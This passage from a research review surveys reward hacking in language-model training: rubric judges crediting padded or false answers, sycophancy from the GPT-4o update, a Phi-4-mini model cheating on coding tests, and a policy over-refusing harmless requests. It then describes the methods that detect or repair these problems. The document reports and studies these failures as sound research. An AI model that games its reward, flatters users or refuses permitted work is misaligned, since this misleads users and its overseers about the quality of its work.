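*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula also fits methods that train a policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) worked out how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. The best achievable gain is roughly proportional to √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that training allows. Once K exceeds log M, further training brings no gain and risks harm. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M,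 which raises the achievable gain by only about 41%.

The true score doesn't always rise and then fall. A reward model that scores every answer exactly 2 points too high still ranks them all correctly, so optimizing against it does no damage. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a similar example and describes an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which the true score can also rise steadily, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

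The proxy score can also rise while the true score falls when the reward comes from written criteria. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a policy trained on medical rubrics and tested on the hard part of HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics. The true score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had declined by step 600, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the true score fell 22 points from its peak.

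### Weak and strong judges

A rubric reward can go wrong because the judge misapplies the criteria or because the criteria leave something out. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, designed an experiment to separate the two causes.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science prompts. Each prompt had its own weighted rubric, and the reward was the share of the total weight that an answer earned. Each subject had two runs that differed only in the judge, which was weak in one (GPT-4o-mini) and strong in the other (GPT-OSS-120B).

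A reference panel of three newer models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, graded the same answers against the same rubrics but had no influence on training. Before training, the strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on about 92% of criteria in both subjects. The weak judge agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers listed the criteria that the training judge had just started to credit and calculated what share of these, by weight, all three panel members rejected. If the judge newly credits ten criteria of equal weight and the whole panel rejects four, the share is 40%.

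| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Part of each figure probably reflects the judge's ordinary mistakes rather than hacking. On the untrained model's medical answers, the strong judge wrongly accepted about 5% of all criteria and wrongly rejected about 3%. The untrained model met only about a quarter of the criteria, so out of 100 criteria, the judge would credit about 27, and 5 of those credits, or 19%, would be wrong. That is within the strong judge's range throughout training. The same calculation for the weak judge gives about 36%, close to its starting figure of 39%. The calculation is rough because it covers all credits, not only new ones, but it suggests that the rise from 39% to 65% is better evidence of reward hacking than either number alone.

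The medical policy trained with the weak judge improved at first. Its score from the reference panel rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the weak judge's own score kept rising. On HealthBench, the policy rose from 0.214 to a peak of 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and kept nearly all of its gain. Later training with the weak judge therefore undid some of the early improvement, but by these measures the policy still ended up better than the original.

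A larger policy didn't change the pattern. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with the weak judge on models of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The larger models earned higher scores from the panel, but the share of wrong new credits again started near 39% and climbed by about 25 percentage points. Gao and colleagues had similarly found that, with opaque rewards, larger policies performed better but overoptimized by about the same amount.

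A panel of three leading models is expensive to consult, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign in the policy. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, collected its answers, and measured how likely the policy would have been to write those answers without the rubric. This likelihood rises as the policy learns what the rubrics reward. In all four runs, it peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, whereas the weak judges' scores didn't indicate when to stop training.

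The same test showed that the untrained model could meet most of the criteria. With the rubric in its prompt, it scored 0.75 on the medical questions, about twice the best score that the policy trained with the weak judge reached without seeing the rubric.

### Three kinds of judge error

Across the four runs, the training judges credited 53,447 criteria that the whole panel rejected. GPT-5.4 wrote a one-sentence explanation of each error, and the researchers grouped the explanations into three kinds.

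In 36% of cases, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion. For example, the criterion might require the answer to name a drug and warn about its main side effect, but the judge gives credit for the name alone. In 35%, the judge credited something the answer never stated, as when an answer recommends a scan without explaining why and the judge supplies the reason itself. In the remaining 29%, the judge matched too loosely, for instance by accepting a mention of high blood pressure where the criterion specified high pressure in the arteries of the lungs.

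The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both judges and hardly changed during training. The policies apparently learned to produce more of the answers that the judges already got wrong, rather than finding new ways to mislead them. The categories are fairly broad, though, and might hide smaller changes.

These are faults in the detector. The criterion describes the right thing, but the judge doesn't measure it properly. In a normal training run, nobody knows the judge's faults in advance, so it is hard to tell when a policy began to exploit them. Wang, Hao and colleagues therefore planted known biases in a rubric judge in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). This let them see when the reward diverged from real quality, and study how easily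 a policy discovers a bias separately from how much it can exploit it.

### When the criteria leave something out

A judge can apply every criterion correctly and still give the worse answer a higher score. Suppose a rubric has ten criteria of equal weight. Nine each give credit for a particular fact or piece of advice, and the tenth gives credit for making no false statements. A short, accurate answer covers four of the nine and scores 0.5. A long answer covers eight but makes three false claims, which together lose it only the tenth criterion, so it scores 0.8.

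Mahmoud and colleagues found this pattern in the medical policy trained with the strong judge. They compared its answers with the original model's on 500 prompts. The three panel models chose the better answer first with the rubric and then without it. Both methods produced a clear winner on 432 prompts. The panel preferred the trained policy on 373 of these (86%) when using the rubric, but preferred the original model on 355 (82%) without it.

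They also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

| | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| Factual correctness | 4.9 | 4.0 |
| Conciseness | 5.7 | 2.8 |
| Relevance | 5.9 | 4.8 |
| Safety | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| Overall | 4.9 | 3.9 |

Only completeness improved, which is what the rubrics mostly rewarded. About 90% of their weight was on criteria that an answer could meet by including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting. Less than 9% was on avoiding something, such as errors or invented details. During training, the share of "include" criteria that the policy met rose from 28% to 43%, while the share of "avoid" criteria fell from 52% to 50%. Safety disclaimers rose most, from 26% to 60%.

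The policy's answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. Keyword stuffing lengthened web pages in a similar way, though the policy added relevant-looking sentences rather than repeated words. Longer answers met more of the "include" criteria but also contained more incorrect claims. These are correlations, since nobody retrained the policy on a rubric that penalized errors more to see whether the padding would disappear.

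Rubrics become this lopsided because a writer with a good reference answer can list the facts in it, but will find it much harder to list in advance the ways an answer can be misleading, bloated or subtly wrong. Shan and Shao describe the result as overfitting to a single rubric, when other rubrics for the same question would have been just as reasonable.

The graders who worked without the rubric still had instructions, which weakens the comparison. Their instructions were to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That is sensible for judging medical answers, but it also penalizes exactly what the trained policy had learned to do, so different instructions might have produced a smaller gap. Two other limitations are that the graders were language models and that each setup had only one training run.

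However, other researchers found the same conflict. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), rubric training on medical consultations raised the policy's coverage of the expected content by 5 points but lowered the appropriateness of its answers by 28 points, to less than half the original level. This happened in every repetition and at both model sizes tested. Two outside judges, working without a rubric, preferred the untrained model, one in about two thirds of pairs and the other in nearly all of them.

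Judge errors also grew in that experiment. Before training, on about a quarter of the physician-written criteria, a judge from the same family as the training judge passed the answer and an outside judge failed it. After training, this happened on nearly half. A single policy can therefore exploit the judge's mistakes and the rubric's omissions at the same time.

A stronger judge helps with both problems but can't eliminate the second. Mahmoud and colleagues found that switching to the strong judge reduced the loss in overall quality from about 2.3 points to 1 in medicine, and from about 1.7 points to 0.3 in science. Even in the science run, graders without the rubric preferred the trained policy only 38% of the time.

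### A probe as the reward

Instead of asking a judge about an answer, a reward can come from a probe that reads a concept in a language model's internal activity. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, tried this at Goodfire, an interpretability company. They wanted to reduce hallucinations, which are false claims that a model states as fact. Their policy was Gemma 3, a Google model with 12 billion parameters, and the system worked in four steps:

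1. One probe finds each factual claim in a long answer, and a second estimates the probability that it is false.
2. If that probability is high, the policy must decide, in a separate exchange, whether to keep the claim, withdraw it or correct it.
3. A third probe scores withdrawals and a fourth scores corrections.
4. The software multiplies the probe's score by ratings for readability and relevance, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

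The researchers trained the probes to imitate the verdicts of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model with access to web search. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800. They estimate that using Gemini instead would have cost about $344,000.

During training, the reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processed the policy's text. If they had read the policy's own activations, training could have changed those activations to raise the reward without improving the text. With a frozen copy, the policy can affect its reward only through what it writes. It could still write text that the probes score too highly.

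The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%, mostly by inserting corrections while the policy was writing rather than by making the policy itself more truthful. For every 100 false claims the original model made, the trained policy made 90 without any help. Inserting corrections prevented another 35, apparently because the policy became more careful after seeing them, and the corrections themselves resolved 13 more. The result also relied on sampling 32 possible responses for each flagged claim and using the probes to help choose among them. With the same monitoring and corrections but no training, the original model's hallucinations fell by roughly 30%.

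Prasad and colleagues checked several ways the policy might have gamed the reward. It made about as many claims as before, averaging 63.4 per answer without the inserted corrections, compared with 63.6 for the original model. To see whether it had lost other abilities, they tested it on ten standard benchmarks, where scores barely moved apart from a two-point drop on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. They also checked whether the answers had become worse in some less obvious way. In a blind test of 1,000 pairs, Gemini picked the trained policy's answer 50.9% of the time, which is close to a tie.

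Finally, the researchers checked whether the trained policy had learned to evade the reward probes. They ran the probes on the policy's own activity and used them to choose the best corrections. This worked about as well as running the probes on the original model, so training hadn't made them useless.

These checks are encouraging, but Gemini both labeled the probes' training data and graded the results. If Gemini systematically accepts some kinds of false claim, the probes could have learned to accept them too, and the final evaluation would miss them. Training also lasted only 360 steps, and the rate of successful corrections was still rising at the end. Early training looked healthy in Gao and colleagues' experiments too. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that a policy might learn to fool the probes if training continued.

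### Combined rewards in ChatGPT

The failed GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows what can happen when a company combines several rewards in a product. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on many rewards, which measure whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow OpenAI's published rules for model behavior, and whether users like them. The weights on these rewards help determine how the model behaves.

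The update added the reward based on users' ratings and also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward, which had limited flattery.

Adding a new reward can change which answer training favors, even if the old reward stays the same. Suppose the primary reward gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6. OpenAI then adds a reward based on user ratings, which gives them 0.3 and 0.8, with a weight of 0.5. The candid answer's total is now 0.95 and the flattering answer's is 1.00, so training favors flattery. Linden had a similar worry about hand-made search rules, which can interact in ways that separate tests don't show.

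The numbers in this example are invented, and OpenAI hasn't published the real ones. OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and didn't support it with an experiment that removed one change at a time. Its shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback.

User ratings are an easy feature to understand, since anyone can say what a thumbs-up measures. This probably helped OpenAI identify a likely cause of the sycophancy within about a week, but it didn't help the company predict the problem. Although staff had been discussing the risk for some time, no test before launch measured sycophancy.

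When some expert testers and the trial users disagreed about the update, OpenAI went with the users, and later said this was "the wrong call." Google tends to trust its raters over users' clicks because clickbait attracts clicks, and flattery can win a thumbs-up in much the same way.

### Readable and opaque rewards compared

None of these results shows whether readable rewards are harder to game than opaque ones. To test that, researchers would have to train the same initial policy separately on each kind of reward, with the same data and amount of optimization, and track its true quality as the reward rose. No such experiment appears to have been published. Two studies come close, but they compare the quality of the finished policies, not how much each one gamed its reward.

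In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), different scorers chose the better of two answers to each prompt, and the same training method then taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer the chosen answers. One scorer was Skywork, an opaque reward model. Another was ArmoRM, with its 19 named scores. A third was a large Qwen model acting as judge, once with a checklist written for each prompt and once without. Two of the five benchmarks, both of which test how well a model follows detailed instructions, gave these results:

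| Scorer | IFEval, strict scoring | InFoBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| Skywork | 68.0 | 82.0 |
| ArmoRM | 70.2 | 83.5 |
| Qwen judge without a checklist | 68.9 | 76.1 |
| Qwen judge with a checklist | 72.6 | 84.1 |

The last two rows are the most useful because they use the same judge model and differ mainly in the checklist. Written criteria clearly helped there. But both benchmarks check whether an answer meets a list of requirements, which suits a policy trained on such lists. On AlpacaEval, which measures general chat quality, Skywork's policy beat the checklist policy by a wide margin.

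This training method also gives a policy little chance to game the scorers. They judged pairs of answers that the original model had already written, so the policy couldn't try out new answers on them. Even so, an early version of the checklist policy sometimes wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer. The researchers suspected reward hacking and gave every checklist an extra criterion calling for a direct response.

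In the other comparison, the policy generated new answers throughout training. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a small Qwen model on medical questions, using either an opaque reward model or rubrics as the reward, with the same reinforcement learning settings for both. It measured how often each trained model beat a stronger Qwen model, and each one's HealthBench score.

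| Reward | Win rate | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on the original policy's answers | 26.8% | 0.304 |
| Reward model trained on those and on Gemini's answers | 30.7% | 0.303 |
| Rubrics written from the prompts alone | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| Rubrics refined with answers from many leading models | 34.4% | 0.351 |

The simple rubrics did no better than the opaque reward models. Rubrics did better only after GPT-4.1 refined them by comparing pairs of excellent answers and writing criteria that distinguished them. The reward models never saw answers from such a wide range of leading models, so the improvement may be due to better data as much as readability. GPT-4.1 also judged the comparisons used to calculate win rates, which could favor policies trained on its own criteria, though the HealthBench scores also favored the refined rubrics.

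The refinement targeted excellent answers because reward errors on them harm the trained policy most. With a KL penalty, the ideal trained policy gives each answer its original probability times exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. If the original policy's rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1, about 63% of the trained policy's answers come from the top-scoring tenth of the original policy's answers. A reward that ranks poor answers correctly but confuses good ones with excellent ones will therefore mislead the policy most of the time.

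The simple rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1 about which answer was better in 66% of pairs from a weaker model, but in only 40% of pairs from a stronger one, counting ties as errors. When Zhang and colleagues trained for longer, policies trained on the simple rubrics peaked early and then declined quickly. Policies trained on the refined rubrics also declined, but much later. The researchers didn't publish a matching long run for the opaque reward model, so we don't know whether it would have failed sooner.

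## Does editing a gamed feature repair the policy?

When engineers change a search ranker, the new formula immediately re-sorts the pages that already exist. Changing a reward does nothing to a policy that has finished training. Its answers change only after more training, so a complete repair takes five steps:

1. Notice the exploit. The reward keeps rising while a policy games it, so engineers need another measure of quality, such as a stronger judge. Readable criteria let them compare the two judges criterion by criterion.
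2. Find the feature that the policy exploits. Readability helps most here, provided the feature's name is accurate.
3. Change that feature. If the features are separate, engineers can edit one and leave the others alone.
4. Train the policy on the new reward. Readability doesn't make this any cheaper.
5. Look for the next exploit. The new reward will have weaknesses too, so engineers go back to the first step.

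Kim's argument that Google's engineers know what to fix is about the second and third steps. In 2026, several teams tested whether repairs at those steps also produce a better policy after the fourth step.

### Repairing a rubric without finding the fault

Finding the faulty criterion can be impractical even when every criterion is in plain English. One training set in *Rubric Dropout* has 29,418 science prompts with about 27 criteria each, or nearly 800,000 criteria. A medical rubric from the same collection, for a question about an elbow injury in small children, requires each of two technical terms to appear at least twice. Anyone who read that requirement would see that it rewards keyword stuffing, but there are too many criteria for anyone to read them all.

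The method avoids the search by hiding a random part of each rubric at every training step. A trick that satisfies one criterion earns no reward when that criterion is hidden. The software scores all 16 answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, because otherwise an answer could score higher just because its criteria were easier.

The researchers trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge that cost about 20 times as much graded the policy's answers to separate test questions. These are the stronger judge's results for the largest model:

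| | Medicine, full rubric | Medicine, half hidden | Science, full rubric | Science, half hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 31.2 | 31.5 | 67.5 | 69.8 |
| Average score, steps 400–600 | 28.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 57.4 |
| Criteria that only the training judge credited | 40.4% | 37.2% | 37.3% | 29.5% |

Hiding criteria hardly changed the policy's peak score, but the score fell less afterwards. In science, it still fell 16.4 points, compared with 21.5 with the full rubric.

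A simple example suggests why the method slows gaming without stopping it. Suppose one answer leads its group by 5 points because of a single criterion, and another leads by 5 points because of five criteria worth 1 point each. With half the criteria hidden, both lead by 2.5 points on average, but the first answer's lead is either 0 or 5, while the second's is usually between 1 and 4. A trick that exploits one criterion therefore gives a noisier training signal, so the policy should learn it more slowly, but the trick still raises the reward on average. The researchers offer this as an intuition and haven't shown that it explains their results.

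Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria check for the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being hidden, all three are hidden together only 12.5% of the time. A second version groups criteria with similar wording and hides each group as a unit. Grouping raised the late scores by another 0.8 to 2.8 points, depending on the subject and model size.

The researchers also tried giving more weight to the criteria on which a prompt's answers differed most. In medicine, the policy trained this way averaged 27.0 late in training, worse than with no repair. The criteria given more weight may have been the ones the policy was learning to game. Nearly all of these results come from single training runs, so small differences could be due to chance.

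Google's ranking updates change what site owners optimize for, much as rubric edits do for a policy. But Google also keeps its features secret, while a policy eventually trains on every criterion in the rubric.

### When easy criteria make up for a missed one

A rubric can also fail because adding up scores lets minor criteria make up for a missing important one. Suppose a rubric for a question about a feverish baby has four equally weighted criteria: say when to seek emergency care, mention fluids, mention rest, and mention a thermometer. An answer that meets all but the first still scores 0.75. Content farms similarly used the right words to make up for thin articles in search rankings.

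*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes protocol-level rubrics, which sort the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a task, such as ruling out emergencies and deciding on tests. The reward is still the share of the total weight that an answer earns, but the answer earns a group's weight only if it meets every criterion in that group. If the four criteria above form one group, the answer without the emergency advice gets 0 for that group. Each group also has a failure clause, such as "delays urgent care." If the clause applies to an answer, the answer gets no credit for the group, whatever else it contains.

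The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts with several versions of the reward. Coverage is the policy's score on detailed rubrics, and appropriateness is its score on physicians' criteria that training didn't use.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, with a lower length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
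| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Groups rewritten, with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Same criteria, one overall score from the judge | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Making answers 42% shorter recovered almost none of it, so length wasn't the main cause. A stronger KL penalty helped only when it was strong enough to stop most of the learning.

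The last row complicates the case for readable rewards. A judge that read the whole list and gave one score did about as well as the groups, even though an engineer can't see or set how much each criterion counts in that score. In science, however, the single score and plain grouping each recovered at most 3.2 points, while the rewritten groups recovered 7.5.

Because the criteria were readable, the researchers could also test the incentives before training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and measured how the reward changed. Under the weighted sum, naming a checklist item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Recommending a needless, risky test had almost no effect. With the rewritten groups, naming an item raised the reward by 2.2 points, and recommending the needless test lowered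 it by 5.8.

Deleting the key advice still lowered the score by only 2.2 points, and the score is still a sum over groups, so a policy can make up for failing one group by passing another. Answers from the repaired policy averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 for the untrained model. Their appropriateness also stayed far below that of the untrained model's answers, and two judges working without a rubric disagreed about which model was better.

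### Rewriting the criteria

Changing the weight or grouping of a vague criterion will not fix it. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) gives the example of a patient who asks how often to have checkups after a heart procedure. Under the rubric, the answer should ask where the patient lives, but the judge gives credit to one that says only that guidelines differ by region.

Mahmoud and colleagues had also found that judges gave credit for content that was not in the answers. Fan and Yoon tested how often this happens by taking 1,000 answers that had earned credit and deleting the content that a criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini did so in 70%.

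Their method changes the reward in three ways while the policy trains:

- The judge scores whether the answer satisfies the criterion, contains the required content, and supports it with evidence. Only the lowest of the three scores counts, so scores of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8 earn 0.1.
- Groups of criteria that the policy fails more often than average gain weight, within limits that keep optional items from outweighing essential ones.
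- A language model rewrites unclear criteria after seeing the policy's answers. For example, "considers the patient's location" might become "asks for the patient's location." The software keeps a rewrite only if it brings the judge closer to a panel of reference judges on separate answers and a reviewer model finds that the requirement hasn't changed.

On the accuracy part of HealthBench's hard questions, Qwen3-4B scored 8.8 before training, 10.6 after ordinary rubric training and 13.0 after training with MetaRubric. But it scored 13.3 with Dr. GRPO, a variant of the training algorithm, and no rubric edits, so a gain of this size doesn't require editing the rubric.

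In the most revealing test, Fan and Yoon trained a fresh model on the finished rubric without revising the rubric further. The model scored 9.0, which recovered 5% of MetaRubric's gain and was lower than the score from ordinary training with the original rubric. On questions about dental X-rays, training on the finished rubric recovered 21% of the gain and again did worse than ordinary training.

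Fan and Yoon suggest that the revisions suited the policy's errors at the time, and that a rubric written for errors late in training may work poorly for a policy that is just starting. If so, engineers can't assume that a repaired rubric will help the next model. Google's signals can also go out of date. Each result comes from a single run, though, so more runs are needed to answer this question.

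Engineers can also look for exploits before training begins. Google's tests can't include pages that nobody has written yet, but with a language model, engineers can write the bad answers themselves. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had one model attack each rubric by writing an answer that met every criterion but had a serious flaw. For example, an answer to "What is the capital of France?" might say that it is Paris, a city in Asia.

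A second model confirms the flaw, and a third rewrites the rubric. The software accepts the new version only if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer finds the other valid criteria intact. The process runs for up to seven rounds and stops early if three in a row produce no accepted change.

The repaired rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the original rubrics and 74.0% for the best rival method. Yang and colleagues then trained three small policies on rubrics for 2,000 prompts. One of them, Qwen2.5-3B, had a length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval of 15.6% before training, 18.2% after training on the original rubrics, and 24.3% after training on the repaired ones. For Qwen3-4B, a stronger model, the repair raised the win rate only from 41.7% to 42.4%.

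These are gains in the finished policies' quality. They don't show how much each policy gamed its rubric, or whether quality would have fallen with longer training. Accuracy stopped improving after several rounds, but the attacker may have run out of ideas while the rubrics still had faults, and a policy in training tries far more than seven answers.

### Working backwards from the policy

Sometimes engineers have a policy that behaves badly but can't inspect the reward that trained it. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that reward from the policy's behavior. With a KL penalty of strength β, ideal training multiplies the probability of an answer with reward r by a factor proportional to exp(r/β). The reward is therefore β times the log of the ratio of new to old probability, plus a constant for each prompt. If training made answer A four times as likely and answer B to the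 same prompt half as likely, A's reward was higher by β · ln 8, or about 2.1β.

In practice, the software trains a new network to pick out the trained policy's answer to a prompt from among four answers by the original model. The network's score is the estimated reward. Beigi and colleagues tested this on policies trained with five known reward models. The estimated and actual rewards ranked two answers the same way in 84 to 88% of cases. Agreement was lowest for ArmoRM, the model with 19 named scores.

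A sparse autoencoder then splits the estimated reward into features. To find the ones tied to hacking, engineers supply about 100 to 500 examples of hacked answers and calculate for each feature:

H = (average contribution on hacked answers − usual average) / usual standard deviation

The method marks features with H above 2 whose average contribution on the hacked answers is positive. For example, a feature that usually adds 0.3 to the reward, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and adds 0.9 on hacked answers has an H of 3. In a policy that had learned to write long answers, the method marked 22 features, whose GPT-4o labels fell into four groups: elaboration, repetition, needless caveats and padded lists. So a single bias can be spread over many features, as it might be in SARM.

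The reward now has a clean part and a hacking part, and Beigi and colleagues tried four ways to train the policy further:

- Method A rewards only the clean part.
- Method B subtracts a multiple of the hacking part from the clean part.
- Method C rewards the clean part but limits the average hacking part, typically to 10–20% of its original level. The penalty grows automatically while the policy exceeds the limit.
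- Method D samples several answers from the policy, picks the best one by method B's score, discards it if its hacking part is still too large, and trains the policy to imitate the rest.

Removing a feature and penalizing it can give different results. Suppose a padded answer's reward has a clean part of 3 and a hacking part of 2, while a concise answer's has 2.8 and 0.2. The original reward adds the two parts, so the padded answer scores higher, 5 to 3. It still scores higher if the hacking part is removed, 3 to 2.8. If half of the hacking part is instead subtracted from the clean part, the concise answer scores higher, 2.7 to 2.

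The results were in the same order. The first two columns come from a test in which a separate reward model supplied the true reward, and the third comes from a policy that had become too cautious:

| Training | True reward | Proxy reward minus true reward | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 3.52 | 1.86 | 23.4% |
| KL penalty | 3.78 | 1.42 | 18.2% |
| Method A | 4.21 | 0.62 | 10.8% |
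| Method B | 4.38 | 0.41 | 8.2% |
| Method C | 4.35 | 0.45 | 8.8% |
| Method D | 4.12 | 0.71 | 11.5% |

Method B closed 78% of the gap between the proxy and true rewards. It also made the cautious policy slightly better at refusing harmful requests, so the policy didn't become less cautious in general. Method D achieved about 80% of the gains with half the compute.

The method repairs a policy only after someone has paid to train it, and the engineers must already know what the hacking looks like. The three kinds of hacking in these experiments were well known. Google's engineers could likewise recognize content farm pages long before they had a signal for them.

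### Does an edit carry over to training?

An engineer would rather fix the reward model before training. In April 2026 Nadaf, who had proposed such edits but not tried them, pointed out that nobody knew whether a policy trained on an edited reward model would stay concise, even if the reward model no longer rewarded verbosity in a test. Beigi and colleagues had shown that editing an estimated reward could change a policy, but they hadn't edited the original reward model.

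The first direct attempt at such an edit was only half of the experiment. Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, collected pairs of answers in which a reward model preferred a hacked answer to a good one. The average difference in the model's internal activity gives a direction for each kind of hack. They then changed the final weights:

new w = w − α · (the part of w that lies along those directions)

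Suppose the weights are 3 and 4, and the hack lies along the first coordinate. A good answer with activity (2, 1) scores 10, and a hacked one with activity (3, 0.5) scores 11. With α = 1, the weights become 0 and 4, so the good answer scores 4 and the hacked one scores 2.

The edit raised accuracy on the targeted hacks by 15 to 36 points across eight reward models, using only a small set of examples and without retraining the reward models. But these tests used pairs of finished answers, and a policy can write answers that weren't in them.

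A different team, also led by Shuang Liu, added the training step in September. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) chose seven concepts in advance, including length, confidence and flattery, and trained one feature of a sparse autoencoder to follow each. In SARM, by contrast, the features are named last. The BiasReducer features matched their names better than those of an ordinary autoencoder, with an average correlation of 0.55 instead of 0.26, but the match was still loose.

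Knowing where a concept appears wasn't enough for the team to work out how to remove it. Editing the weights along the autoencoder's own direction for a concept raised accuracy on three tests of bias by about half a point, while editing along the direction in which the model's activity varied with the concept raised it by 6 to 16 points. Nadaf similarly found that a part's contribution doesn't predict its effect.

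The team then trained two small policies on a reward model called RM-Mistral-7B, once in its original form and once with edits. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the answers:

| Policy | Reward model | Quality (1–10) | Verbosity | Flattery | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Before training | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
| | Original | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
| | Edited | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
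| Llama-3.2-3B | Before training | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| | Original | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| | Edited | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

The edit carried over to the policy. For Qwen, it prevented about three quarters of the increase in verbosity, though verbosity still ended slightly above its starting level. For Llama, verbosity fell below its starting level with no real loss of quality.

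This answers Nadaf's question for one reward model, two small policies and biases that the team had named in advance. The policies also started fresh, so the experiment shows that an edit can prevent a bad habit but doesn't show whether it can remove one a policy has already learned. The edit raised the reward model's accuracy from 20% to 56% on pairs in which style favored the worse answer, which still leaves many errors for a policy to exploit in a longer run.

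### What an edit can break

A penalty works only if it takes away more reward than the exploit adds. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) compared two penalties on coding tasks where models could cheat. Without a repair, Phi-4-mini cheated 99.9% of the time and solved only 1.2% of a set of LeetCode problems. Reducing the reward in proportion to its size worked better than subtracting a fixed amount, because cheating earned high rewards. For example, if cheating earns 3.5 and an honest attempt earns 1, a fixed penalty of 2 leaves cheating with 1.5, which is still more than the honest attempt, while a 90% cut leaves it with 0.35.

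Even a large penalty applies only to what the detector catches. A policy that loses reward for one kind of padding could learn another kind that the detector misses, as spammers did when search engines began filtering out repeated words. The experiments above mostly measured the exploits that researchers were trying to fix, so they would have missed many new ones that took their place.

An edit can also hurt good answers. HARVE improved GRM-Llama-3.2, a reward model with 3 billion parameters, from 46% to 83% on the targeted hacks and from 32% to 64% on hard chat questions, but the model fell from 36% to 29% on hard math questions. For all eight reward models, the team chose an α above 1, which turns the reward for a direction into a penalty. Good answers that share the direction then lose points too, much as Panda hurt some sites that weren't content farms.

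Yang and colleagues saw a similar problem when they let a model list possible flaws in a rubric without writing an answer to prove them. On hard chat questions, rubrics repaired this way were right 69% of the time, down from 75% before the repair. The extra criteria probably penalized good answers for faults that didn't matter.

Finally, repairs accumulate and can interact, as Linden warned about Google's hand-made rules. MetaRubric revised 45% of the 10,448 criteria in its HealthBench training data, and the average criterion grew from 41 to 46 words. BiasReducer chooses up to four of its seven edits for each new dataset, which allows 98 combinations, so engineers no longer have a single reward model to inspect. Rubrics don't have to grow much, though. Yang and colleagues mostly rewrote criteria instead of adding them, and on one benchmark their average rubric grew only from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria.

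## How is a policy in training unlike a website owner?

Economists and computer scientists have built general models of gaming, in which one side sets a scoring rule and the other side responds. Each model makes a few assumptions, such as that faking a feature takes money or effort. Some of these assumptions hold for websites but not for policies, so lessons from search that depend on them may not apply to training.

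### Gaming at a cost

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule that accepts or rejects applicants. Contestant sees the rule and may change an applicant's features before Jury applies it, but every change subtracts from Contestant's payoff. Jury wants to accept the applicants who deserved it before any changes.

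Contestant gets +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, so turning a rejection into an acceptance gains 2. Contestant therefore makes a change only if it costs less than 2.

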